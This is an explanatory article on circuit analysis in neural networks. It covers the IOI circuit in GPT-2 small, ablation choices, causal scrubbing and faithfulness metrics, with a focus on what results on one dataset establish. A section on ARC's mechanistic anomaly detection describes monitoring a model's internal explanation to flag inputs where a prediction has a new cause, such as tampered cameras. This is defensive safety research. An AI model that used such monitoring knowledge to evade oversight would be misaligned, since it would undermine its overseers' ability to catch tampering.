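# Dataset-relative and general mechanism claims in neural network circuit analysis

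## Circuits, tasks and the prompts that stand for them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out what computation a trained neural network carries out. One of its main products is the circuit, a small part of a network that researchers propose as responsible for some behaviour, such as continuing a repeated phrase or adding two numbers. The evidence for a circuit nearly always comes from experiments on one set of prompts (a prompt is the text that the model has to continue). People often treat the circuit as an account of how the model does the task wherever it comes up, which is a larger claim than the experiments test. The field has no settled rules for inferring how a model does a task in general from results on one set of prompts. In November 2026, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) were still asking in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs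 a Logic of Inference* what a given result establishes about a mechanism and what it leaves open.

### A transformer as a graph

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. It then produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next.

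Most circuit work relies on the picture of this process set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a list of numbers, the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from the stream and add their output back to it. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it gives a weight to that token and every earlier one (it "attends" to the ones with high weight) and adds information it has read from them to the stream at that position. An MLP layer, a small conventional network, works on one position at a time. At any depth, the stream is just the sum of the original token's numbers and everything the components have added so far, and it does no processing itself.

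Because each component adds its output to a shared sum, a head in layer 2 can feed a head in layer 9 directly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) explains that the whole model can therefore be drawn as a graph, in which the nodes are components and an edge runs from each component to every later one that its output could reach. The graph is large even for a small model. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with twelve layers of twelve heads each.

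A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, usually a sparse one. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small continues with a two-digit number above 17, and Conmy and colleagues' automated search kept 68 edges for that behaviour. Researchers choose whether to divide the model into whole heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or heads at particular token positions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats "circuit" as an operational term whose meaning depends on how researchers draw the graph, pick the edges and score the result.

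### Ablation

To find out what a subgraph does alone, researchers have to switch off the rest of the model. They do this by ablation, which overwrites a component's activation (the numbers it outputs) with a substitute rather than removing the component, because later components still need some input from it. Ablation has three common forms, which can be illustrated with a head that raises the logit of "Mary" at the end of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

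Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. This removes the signal for "Mary" along with everything else the head adds, including whatever it adds on every sentence. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over a set of other inputs, called the reference distribution. If those inputs are similar sentences with many different names, the part of the output that represents "Mary" averages out, while the part indicating that a name comes next remains. Resampling ablation uses the head's output on one other input, such as the same sentence with Gary, Nora and Naomi in the three name slots, so the rest of the model receives a signal for different names.

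People disagree about which to use. One reason to prefer means to zeros is that zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on a head's average output as a fixed offset. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling because more interpretability projects have used it. They also cite Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who argued for it in 2022 on the basis that zeros and means both take the model too far from activations it could actually have.

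The choice of ablation also affects what the circuit has to contain. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this with a tiny transformer built directly from a known program, so its algorithm is known. At every position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The model uses one of its edges only for the position of each token. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling preserves that information and the circuit can omit the edge, but replacing the edge's values with zeros destroys the information, so the circuit must include it. The same prompts and algorithm therefore have two correct circuits, depending on the ablation. Miller and colleagues conclude that one cannot separate a task from the ablation that tests it, and I think "correct circuit for these prompts" is undefined until the ablation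 is specified.

### Indirect object identification

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI). It is the best-known circuit in a language model. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". John is the subject of the second clause, and Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object.

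Wang and colleagues score the model mainly by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John". The measure ignores every word except the two names. The right name's average probability was 49%, so about half of the probability went to other words.

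A simple algorithm is enough to get these sentences right:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove the name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues propose that 26 attention heads carry out the task. They found these heads by working backwards from the output, replacing what one head sends along a chosen route with what it sends when the model reads another sentence, and measuring how much the logit difference fell. The circuit is easier to follow from input to output.

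At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads get the same information less directly. Earlier in the model, previous-token heads mark the word after the first "John" ("went") as following a "John", and the induction heads match that mark to the second "John". At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read this information from the second "John" and use it to steer the name mover heads away from John. The name movers, also at "to", attend to the names in the sentence and copy what they attend to into the output, which is mostly "Mary" because John has been suppressed.

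| Group | Heads (layer.head, from zero) | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | word after the first "John" | mark the word as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | the same, by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final word | turn the name movers away from "John" |
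| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final word | copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final word | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | two in layer 9 (9.0, 9.7), four in layer 10 (10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10) and two in layer 11 (11.2, 11.9) | final word | take over when the name movers are off |

Some of these roles have fairly direct support. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending perfectly to a name, that name ranked among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Other results suggest that the three-step account is too simple. Switching off all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. The step described as removing the repeated name also turns out to work mostly by avoiding the position where that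 name first appeared. When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with output from altered sentences, reversing the information about position lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so that the model favoured "John". Reversing the information about which name was repeated lowered it only to 1.77.

### The task and the dataset

Anyone who understands the phrase "indirect object identification" can keep inventing instances of it, such as sentences with three people in them, sentences in the passive, or sentences about Siobhan and Oluwaseun. But researchers can only run a model on particular prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) write in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a task is a human concept without a formal specification, and that researchers make it testable by building a dataset to represent it. Conmy and colleagues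 define the task as the prompts themselves, with one set on which the model's predictions show a pattern and another on which the pattern is missing.

The IOI dataset comes from fifteen templates, sentences with slots such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". Each template also has a version with the first two names swapped. The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Templates, orders and names alone give 297,000 combinations, but the sentences vary little. Every filler is a single token so that words line up across sentences when researchers average activations. As a result, the dataset contains no name that GPT-2 splits into two tokens.

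The paper introduces the task with the sentence about Mary, John and the drink, but that sentence fits none of the fifteen templates in the paper's appendix. The nearest template begins with "After" instead of "When". That difference is unlikely to matter, but applying the circuit even to this example goes slightly beyond the data.

Choosing a reference distribution also involves a decision about the task. Wang and colleagues ablate by substituting average activations over the same templates filled with three unrelated names. Averages over the IOI sentences themselves would have kept the information that some name is repeated, since every IOI sentence repeats one, and the circuit would have received part of the answer without computing it.

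Researchers have a practical reason to study language models on narrow datasets. They have reverse-engineered small models on every input in the models' training distribution, but Conmy and colleagues call that intractable for language models at present. An experiment like the IOI one is possible only because its dataset is narrow and regular.

### Two claims about the same circuit

Write D for the evaluation dataset, the prompts on which researchers score a circuit. For IOI, the two readings of the evidence come to this:

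- **Dataset-relative claim:** on sentences from the fifteen templates, with all other heads set to their averages over the three-name sentences, the 26 heads recover 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference.
- **General mechanism claim:** whenever a sentence calls for an indirect object that it has already named, GPT-2 small supplies it by using these heads to find the names, remove the repeated one and output the one left.

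The dataset-relative claim can be true while the general one is false, and for somebody who wants to know what the model will do with a new sentence, only the general one is much use. Consider a version of the example in which an extra sentence, "Mary had a good day", comes between the trip to the store and the gift. Both names now occur twice, so the algorithm removes both and has nothing left to output. The general claim therefore predicts trouble. From the dataset-relative claim nothing follows, because D has no such sentences. (Wang and colleagues tried some, and GPT-2 small did make many more mistakes.)

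Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that this kind of prediction is much of what people want from an explanation. They point out that a "task" usually covers far more instances than anyone has listed. They also raise the possibility that a search finds an internal variable that the model uses only on the narrow set of inputs included in the search.

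Something similar happens in small models. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to tell balanced strings of brackets from unbalanced ones. They chose the training strings so that two rules always agreed, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other requiring every bracket to be properly nested. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind. On strings like "())(", where the counts match but the nesting fails, some models followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule. A few one-layer models went by the first bracket alone, a shortcut they could not have been using on the familiar strings. The effect of ablating a head on familiar strings was only weakly correlated with its effect on the new ones. The models were tiny and their training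 data was deliberately ambiguous, so the result doesn't show how often a language model behaves this way. It does show that near-perfect performance on D isn't enough to identify the general rule a model follows.

There is also evidence that a mechanism found on one set of inputs can help predict whether a model will answer correctly on others. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, start from mechanisms that hold up on ordinary inputs and then change the inputs, for example by using names from other languages in IOI or replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign in a question about prices. For each new input, they check whether the model still computes the mechanism's key variables and use the result to predict whether its answer will be right. Over five tasks, their best method beat earlier ones by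 13.84% on average on AUC-ROC, a standard measure of how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. The check is informative because the mechanism doesn't always carry over to the new inputs.

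## Causal scrubbing explains an average over a dataset

Wang and colleagues described GPT-2 small's algorithm for IOI in general terms and then scored the circuit on their fifteen templates. Causal scrubbing, a method for testing hypotheses about what happens inside a network, includes the dataset from the start, as part of what a hypothesis has to explain. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* in 2022.

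### The behaviour and the hypothesis

Causal scrubbing explains the expectation of a function f on a dataset D, which is the average of f(x) over inputs x from D. The function returns a number that measures the behaviour of interest. Usually that number is the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. In that case f covers both the model and the scoring rule, and each item in D includes the right answer (the label) along with the text. A low average loss depends on both the model and D. The same model may have a different average on other inputs, and that average may have a different explanation.

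*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer write-up by the same team (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues), explains why they settled for an average. Matching the model's full spread of outputs would mean explaining its noise as well. Even a network with random, untrained weights produces some spread of outputs, which would need explaining although the network does nothing interesting. The drawback of averaging is that errors on different inputs can cancel.

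A hypothesis has three parts:

- G is a graph of the calculations that produce f. Researchers can redraw it as they like, for example by splitting a head's output into a sum of two terms, as long as it gives the same result as f on every possible input, whether or not the input is in D.
- I, the interpretation, is a graph whose nodes compute features that a person can understand, such as whether a number is above 3.
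- c, the correspondence, pairs each node of I with its own node of G. Wherever one node feeds another in I, there must be a connection between their partners in G.

Under the hypothesis, any node of G without a partner is unimportant for the behaviour. The correspondence only pairs nodes and doesn't specify how a list of numbers encodes each feature. The method therefore tests a fairly weak claim, that inputs sharing a feature's value are interchangeable for the paired component.

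### Swapping activations

Redwood Research illustrates the procedure with a small model that reads three numbers, z1, z2 and z3. Component A checks whether z1 is above 3, and component B checks whether z2 is. The output is true if either check succeeds. Component C also feeds into the output, but under the hypothesis it has no effect.

If that hypothesis is right, many swaps should be harmless. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have z1 above 3, so A's activation on one can stand in for its activation on the other. C's activation can come from any input at all. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis permits, all in the same run:

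1. Draw a reference input from D and keep its label for scoring.
2. Start at the output and look at each component that feeds it.
3. If the component has a partner in I, pick a random input from D on which the partner's feature has the same value as on the current input. Then repeat the procedure for whatever feeds that component, with the new input as the current one.
4. If the component has no partner, use its activation on a random input from D. (Unimportant components that feed the same node share one random input.)
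5. Once all the incoming activations are in place, run the component on them and pass the result forward.

Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7), with the label "true". The algorithm first picks another input on which the output should be true, perhaps (8, 0, 4). For A it needs an input with z1 above 3, because 8 is, and might pick (4, 9, 1). For B it needs an input with z2 at 3 or below, because 0 is, and might pick (1, 2, 5). C gets (2, 7, 7). A's values for z2 and z3 come from another input, since under the hypothesis A uses only z1. A's check succeeds, B's fails, and the output is true, which matches the label even though no component was run on the reference input.

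The scrubbed expectation is the average of f over many such runs. If the hypothesis is correct, this average should equal the ordinary expectation. If the hypothesis leaves out information the model needs, the swaps usually destroy that information and the loss rises.

Causal scrubbing draws the reference inputs, the inputs that agree on a feature, and the random inputs for unimportant components from D. D is therefore both the evaluation dataset and the reference distribution, whereas the IOI experiments used a separate set of sentences for each.

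Chan and colleagues also prove that the inputs picked at each step follow the same distribution as D. The reference input does so by construction. At each step, the values of some feature divide D into groups, and the next input is picked at random from the current input's group. If the current input follows D's distribution, it falls into each group as often as D's inputs do, so the next input follows that distribution too. The same argument applies at every step back to the start of the graph. Every input therefore comes from D, but scrubbing combines activations from different inputs, so a later component can receive a combination that no single input in D would produce.

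To compare hypotheses, the team converts losses into a percentage of loss recovered:

(shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (shuffled loss − model's loss)

The shuffled loss comes from scoring the model's outputs against the labels of other random inputs, so the zero point of the scale also depends on D. A hypothesis that every detail of every component matters permits no swaps and recovers 100%, while a hypothesis that the output is unrelated to the input recovers 0%. The percentage can also fall below 0% or exceed 100%, and *Causal scrubbing* warns in its appendix that it is "not very meaningful as a fraction".

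### One hypothesis on two datasets

The model with z1 and z2 is simple enough that we can work out by hand what happens when D changes. Let the labels follow the model's own rule, so the model is always right. Let f be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the expectation of f is the accuracy. The hypothesis that A checks z1 and B is unimportant is wrong as an account of the model, because it leaves out half of the rule.

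Suppose first that z1 is above 3 in half of D's inputs and z2 never is. B's activation now comes from a random input, but B's check fails on every input in D, so the swap changes nothing. A's activation comes from an input that matches the reference input on z1. The output is right every time, so the hypothesis recovers 100%.

Now suppose z1 and z2 are each above 3 half the time, independently. When z1 is above 3 in the reference input, the output and the label are both true whatever B does. In the other half of cases, the label depends on the reference input's z2 but the output depends on another input's z2, so they agree half the time. The scrubbed model is therefore right in 1/2 + 1/4 = 75% of cases. With shuffled labels, the output and the label are each true three-quarters of the time, independently, so they match in 9/16 + 1/16 = 62.5% of cases. The hypothesis recovers (75 − 62.5) ÷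 (100 − 62.5), or one third.

The model and the hypothesis are the same in both calculations. More generally, let z2 be above 3 with probability q and leave z1 as it was. The scrubbed accuracy is then 1 − q(1 − q), the accuracy with shuffled labels is (1 + q²)/2, and the share recovered simplifies to (1 − q)/(1 + q). This gives the one third above for q = 0.5, 82% for q = 0.1, and 98% for q = 0.01. Leaving out a part of the mechanism that matters on one input in a hundred therefore lowers the hypothesis's score by two points. Leaving out a part that never matters on D does not lower the score at all, because scrubbing on D can only test what varies in D.

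Correlation causes a related problem. Suppose that in every input in D, either both z1 and z2 are above 3 or neither is. A hypothesis that reversed the components' roles, with A checking z2 and B checking z1, could still get a perfect score, provided it let each component take its input whole. Any two inputs that match on whether z2 is above 3 also match on whether z1 is, so the wrong features permit the same swaps as the right ones. On a dataset where z1 and z2 vary independently, this hypothesis would recover nothing. Redwood Research lists this among the method's limitations, noting that it cannot distinguish two features that coincide perfectly on D and that the penalty for confusing two that nearly coincide is small.

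D can also be too sparse. If a feature has some value on only one input in D, the only permitted swap is with that same input, which tests nothing. The team's example is a feature that depends on a particular first name at token positions 12, 45 and 317 of a web page and a particular last name at three other positions. Probably only one page in the dataset fits that description. More data, or a way to generate inputs with the right property, would help.

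### The parenthesis checker

The team first applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer, with three layers of two heads each, that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They had already worked out by hand roughly how it does so. At each position, head 0.0 computes the proportion of opening parentheses from there to the end of the string. MLP layers use these proportions to test whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses (the count test) and whether, reading from the right, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones (the nesting test). A balanced string passes both tests. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 then carry the result of the count test to the position where the model gives its answer, and head 2.1 does the same for the nesting test.

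Chan and colleagues turned this account into a series of hypotheses and scrubbed each on 2,000 samples. The row for a constant guess was added for this report and is calculated from the share of strings that are balanced, about 26%.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the count test, 2.1 the nesting test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
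| The same, but 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Adds how 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Adds instead how 2.1 gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Adds both | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Labels shuffled | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| Constant guess | 0.57 | 87% | 74% |

The scores fall as the hypotheses get more specific, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps. Testing the last hypothesis mixes activations from up to 51 strings in a single run. Its loss is about the sum of the losses of the two hypotheses it combines, so the small inaccuracies in each seem to add up.

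The second and third rows show the correlation problem in a real network. The team's first version left out the check on the opening parenthesis and still recovered 88%. They note that this result alone would have given no clear sign that something was missing. Most strings that fail the full test also fail the plain count, so the two features are hard to tell apart on this D.

After publication, the team pointed out that the full hypothesis, with a loss of 1.22, does worse than a model that ignores its input and always gives a 26% chance of "balanced". On the percentage scale, such a model would recover about 87%, which is higher than the scores of two hypotheses in the table. This is possible because the ordinary model is very confident. Shuffling the labels leaves it confident but often wrong, which produces a much higher loss than the constant guess, so almost any model scores well relative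 to the shuffled loss of 4.30. The team still consider the explanation meaningful, arguing that scrubbing preserves the model's confidence and that simply rescaling that confidence should bring the loss below that of the constant guess. The accuracies give this some support, since the scrubbed model is right 82% of the time and always answering "unbalanced" is right 74% of the time. But measured by accuracy, the full hypothesis recovers only a little over half of the distance between shuffled labels and the ordinary model, so the result depends on the choice of f as well as the choice of D.

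D was also narrower than the model's training data because the team left out strings designed to fool other models. They did this partly for convenience and partly because this model performs poorly on those strings. They say they are trying to explain the model's low loss on randomly generated strings, and that its behavior on harder strings may need a subtly different explanation.

### False hypotheses with good scores

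Even on D, a good score doesn't guarantee a true hypothesis. In one experiment, Chan and colleagues split head 2.1's input at each position into several terms and drew the terms from different strings. Recovery rose from 77% to 84%, although this more specific hypothesis should have lowered it. The original hypothesis had missed some evidence of imbalance in the input, and mixing terms from several strings diluted that evidence so that it no longer reduced recovery. The team rejects the improvement as illegitimate.

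They also construct an extreme case in which a model has to guess the last bit of a scrambled number because it cannot compute it. Half the questions are easy, scoring 2 points if right and −1 if wrong. The rest are hard, scoring 10 if right and −20 if wrong. "I don't know" always scores 0. The model guesses on easy questions and declines hard ones, for an average of 0.25 points. If the hypothesis is, falsely, that the model answers hard questions correctly, scrubbing replaces each hard question with a random input that has the same output under the hypothesis. Half the time this is another hard question, which the model declines. The other half it is an easy question on which the model happens to guess the bit that the original hard question required, which scores 10 points. The scrubbed model averages about 2.6 points, roughly ten times the real model's average, because scrubbing used the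 correct answers to choose the replacement inputs.

As a remedy, they suggest an adversary who may add details to a hypothesis, for example by requiring that certain activations come from the same input. If an addition changes the score a lot, the hypothesis had left out something that matters. They had not worked out how to combine two hypotheses that divide up the model in incompatible ways, which the adversary would sometimes need to do.

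### Induction heads on selected web text

The second application involved a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Induction heads, which also appear in the IOI circuit, help a model continue a repeated phrase. If a text contains "Mr. Dursley" and later "Mrs. Durs", the model should predict "ley" next. On the standard account, a previous-token head in the first layer marks the earlier "ley" as following "urs", much as in the IOI circuit, and an induction head in the second layer attends to the marked token and copies "ley" to the output.

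To test the account, the team needed a D on which induction matters. They took passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and kept those ending in one of a chosen set of tokens. After these tokens, looking for earlier repetitions predicts the next token noticeably better than two-token frequencies do. The team didn't check whether repetition helped in any particular passage, because they also wanted to explain how the model decides when to use induction. On this D, the model's loss was 0.160. Running the two induction heads on unrelated text raised it to 0.213, and the team reported the percentage of that 0.053 gap that each hypothesis closed. These percentages therefore have a different zero point from the ones for parentheses.

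An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and then copies values from there. Chan and colleagues tested the standard account of each part separately. The hypothesis that values come straight from the tokens recovered 90%, the hypothesis about keys 79%, and the hypothesis about queries 51%. When all three hypotheses were tested together, they recovered 35%.

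They then added what it had missed:

- Induction heads also rely on how other first-layer heads transform the current token and the one before it. Allowing for this raised the total to 62%.
- They match sequences of up to three tokens and not just one, which brought the total to 76%.
- Three first-layer heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. Treating these as if they attended to the current token itself raised the total to 86%.

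An optional further step, covering some odd behaviour around curly quotation marks and words such as "a", brought the figure to 89%. The simple explanation about "Dursley" fairly describes what induction does, but it accounts for barely a third of what these heads contribute on this sample of web text.

### The scope that the authors set

Induction heads seem to do more than copy exact repetitions. They also raise the probability of tokens that only resemble the earlier continuation, and they respond more strongly when several tokens in a row match. The researcher decides whether an explanation has to cover these effects because, as Chan and colleagues write, "the choice of your dataset determines which of these behaviors would be included". They add that testing a hypothesis on a subset of the data amounts to making a weaker hypothesis, with no claims about anything outside the subset. They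 also describe the IOI circuit as an explanation of low loss on a synthetic distribution, which is close to the dataset-relative claim about it.

They also don't treat a good score as sufficient. In a footnote, they recommend also judging an interpretation by "downstream tasks like predicting out-of-distribution behavior or producing adversarial examples". That test would refute the hypothesis that passed perfectly for the first model in the z1 and z2 example, on the D where z2 is never above 3. For an input outside that D, with z1 = 1 and z2 = 8, the hypothesis predicts "false" but the model outputs "true".

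Buck Shlegeris, one of the team, moved further in this direction after publication. In the discussion below Redwood Research's post, Shlegeris regretted having thought the percentages were easy to interpret and wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." Shlegeris would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct. That seems too generous for a claim about the model in general. In the z1 and z2 example, a hypothesis that omits half of the rule scores 95% whenever z2 is above 3 on about one input in forty. Shlegeris proposed using the percentage to search for explanations and then judging them by whether they help with something else, such as finding inputs that break the model. In a later review, Shlegeris described the work's main contribution as negative results about interpretability, which led the team to give up the field within months.

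Testing explanations by their predictions has since become more common. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours of language models and edited the prompts to find their causes. AI agents with tools for reading a model's activations predicted the effects of the edits no better than agents that had only read the transcript. Those tools are not causal scrubbing, but both need to yield correct predictions about prompts that nobody has tried yet.

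### Why anyone would want an explanation limited to D

An explanation tied to D seems less useful than a general one for predicting what a model will do with new inputs, but Redwood's team had another use in mind. The idea came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, also from 2022, sets out a plan that relies on the explanation being tied to a particular dataset.

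ARC imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. In the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. A thief who tampered with the cameras or left a convincing fake could produce the same picture. The model's prediction would be the same in either case, but the model should arrive at it differently. ARC therefore wants to explain why the model predicts a visible diamond on the training set, then check whether that explanation still applies to each new input and flag the inputs where it doesn't.

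Written in symbols, this is almost the set-up of causal scrubbing. Given a function f, a training set D and a new input x*, the question is how much of the difference between f(x*) and the average of f on D comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on D. ARC names causal scrubbing as one candidate for the notion of explanation the plan needs, alongside its own work on heuristic arguments, which, unlike proofs, can be overturned by further arguments.

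One of ARC's suggested test cases is a language model that answers "yes" when asked whether at least one of two statements is true. The model may answer this way because it represents the first statement as true or because it represents the second as true, and a good detector should distinguish the two cases. This is the z1 and z2 example in words. On the D where z2 is never above 3, the output is "true" only because of z1. If a new input has z1 = 1 and z2 = 8, the model again outputs "true", but the explanation from D does not account for that output. The hypothesis that left out B was a bad account of the model, but a detector needs that hypothesis to notice that the output has a new cause.

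In practice, a full explanation of the behaviour on D might include tampering among the normal reasons, because a capable model may give tampering a small probability even on clean training data. ARC proposes choosing a small number ε that is larger than the share of the behaviour on D that tampering could account for. The detector then checks every part of the explanation that by itself covers at least 1 − ε of that behaviour, and flags a new case as suspicious if any of those parts fails to account for it. In the example above, the part involving z1 accounts for all of the behaviour on D but none of it on the new input, so the detector would flag that input even if the full explanation included z2.

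The obvious drawback is false alarms. Suppose the training data contains no attempted robberies, and the AI system then stops a robber in some clever way. The diamond stays on camera because it is safe, but for a reason that never occurred in D, so the detector may flag this as readily as tampering. ARC proposes to use several sensors and look for the point where their causes converge. Whether no one tried to steal the diamond or the AI stopped a robber, the diamond's safety causes both the camera and a pressure plate underneath it to read normally. With tampering, that common cause is missing. At the time, ARC had postponed work on this idea until the details of explanations were clearer, and it considered finding explanations for large models difficult and perhaps impossible.

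The plan depends on the difference between dataset-relative and general claims about a mechanism, because if an account of the mechanism on D also held for every other input, there would be no inputs to flag.

### Causal abstraction

At about the same time, researchers at Stanford were developing a similar method, causal abstraction, from the theory of causation. Under this method, a simple model explains a complicated one if changing the complicated model and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then making the matching change. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces its use on neural networks to work from 2020 on why transformers do well on certain inferences involving negation and word meaning. Geiger (2025, *Journal of Machine Learning Research*) describes causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and other methods in the language of causal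 abstraction.

Both methods pair a small graph with a large one and test the pairing by swapping activations between inputs. Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that leave every feature in the interpretation unchanged, and checks that the average behaviour stays the same. The Stanford method also makes swaps that change a feature, and checks that the output changes as the interpretation predicts. The model in the earlier example outputs "false" on the input (1, 0, 0), and the interpretation predicts that giving A its activation from (8, 0, 0) will flip the output to "true". Testing such swaps guards against a weakness of causal scrubbing, which accepts the empty hypothesis that everything matters because that hypothesis permits no swaps. Causal scrubbing, however, can combine activations from more inputs in one run, so each method rejects some hypotheses that the other accepts.

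The methods also summarise results differently. Causal scrubbing compares two averages over D, whereas the Stanford method compares outputs one case at a time. Some of the papers then report the size of the largest subset of inputs on which the hypothesis holds exactly, meaning that every swap within the subset has the predicted effect. For the hypothesis that only z1 matters, on the dataset where z1 and z2 vary independently, causal scrubbing gives a score of one third. The largest subset on which the hypothesis holds exactly is half of D, for instance all the inputs where z2 is at most 3. Unlike the score, this result includes a description of where the hypothesis works, so a researcher can check whether a new input fits the description before relying on the hypothesis.

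## Faithfulness scores and what they average over

To use causal scrubbing, researchers have to propose what each component computes. In most circuit research, they only list the components and connections that matter. They test the list by ablating everything that isn't on it, running what remains on D, and comparing the results with the full model's. This comparison gives a faithfulness score, which researchers usually rely on when they say that a circuit explains a task. Researchers calculate faithfulness in several ways and often define it ad hoc, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, which introduces a benchmark for interpretability methods.

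### Four ways to compare a circuit with the model

Wang and colleagues take the logit difference on each IOI sentence while only the circuit runs normally. They call the average over IOI sentences F(C), and the same average for the full model F(M). Their faithfulness score is the gap between the two:

|F(M) − F(C)|

A perfect circuit scores 0. The 26 heads have an average of 3.10 against the model's 3.56, so their gap is 0.46. Because the gap is in logits, it is hard to compare across tasks, and taking the absolute value hides its direction. Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, and its gap was only 0.1. By this measure, half of the heads do better than all of them. (The authors still prefer the larger circuit, because it behaves more like the model when they switch off further heads in both.)

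Dividing the averages gives the plain ratio:

F(C) ÷ F(M)

For the IOI circuit, this ratio is 3.10 ÷ 3.56, or 87%, the figure people quote. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues call the ratio soft faithfulness in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025). They also report hard faithfulness, which is whether the circuit and the model predict the same token. They consider hard faithfulness closer to actual behaviour, though the ratio is more common.

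The plain ratio is misleading when a fully ablated model still scores above zero. Miller and colleagues give the example of a model that has to name which of three sports an athlete plays. With every component set to its average, the model is right about a third of the time, the same as guessing, so a circuit that contributed nothing would get credit for those answers. With resampling, the fully ablated model is never right, because the substitute activations come from an athlete in a different sport and encode that wrong answer.

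The normalised score corrects for this starting point. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define it as

(m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the chosen metric averaged over D, M is the full model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with everything ablated. The score is the share of the distance from the empty circuit to the full model that the circuit covers. Marks and colleagues describe m(∅) as the model's "prior" performance, which it reaches with information about the task but none about the particular input. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use the same formula but replace m(∅) with the model's performance on altered prompts. They also take their substitute activations from those prompts, so for them the two quantities are the same: a model whose every activation comes from an altered prompt is just a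 model reading that prompt.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) writes the averages out in full:

E[m(C, x) − m(∅, x)] ÷ E[m(M, x) − m(∅, x)]

Here E is the average over prompts x from D. D appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so changing it changes both the circuit's measured performance and the standard it is compared against.

KL divergence compares the probabilities that the circuit and the model give to every token in the vocabulary:

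sum over tokens t of p_M(t) × log(p_M(t) ÷ p_C(t))

Researchers average this over prompts, usually at the last token position, as Makou and colleagues do. The value is 0 for a perfect match, is never negative, and has no upper limit. Researchers can use it for any task without choosing a right and a wrong answer.

KL divergence can also detect differences that the logit difference misses. Suppose that on some IOI sentence GPT-2 small gives "Mary" 49% and "John" 1.4%, while a circuit gives them 4.9% and 0.14% and spreads the remainder over the other words in the same proportions as the model. The odds of "Mary" against "John" are the same, so the logit difference is too, and the plain ratio is exactly 1. The KL divergence is about 0.84 (with natural logarithms), because the circuit gives the two names a total of about 5%, compared with about 50% in the model.

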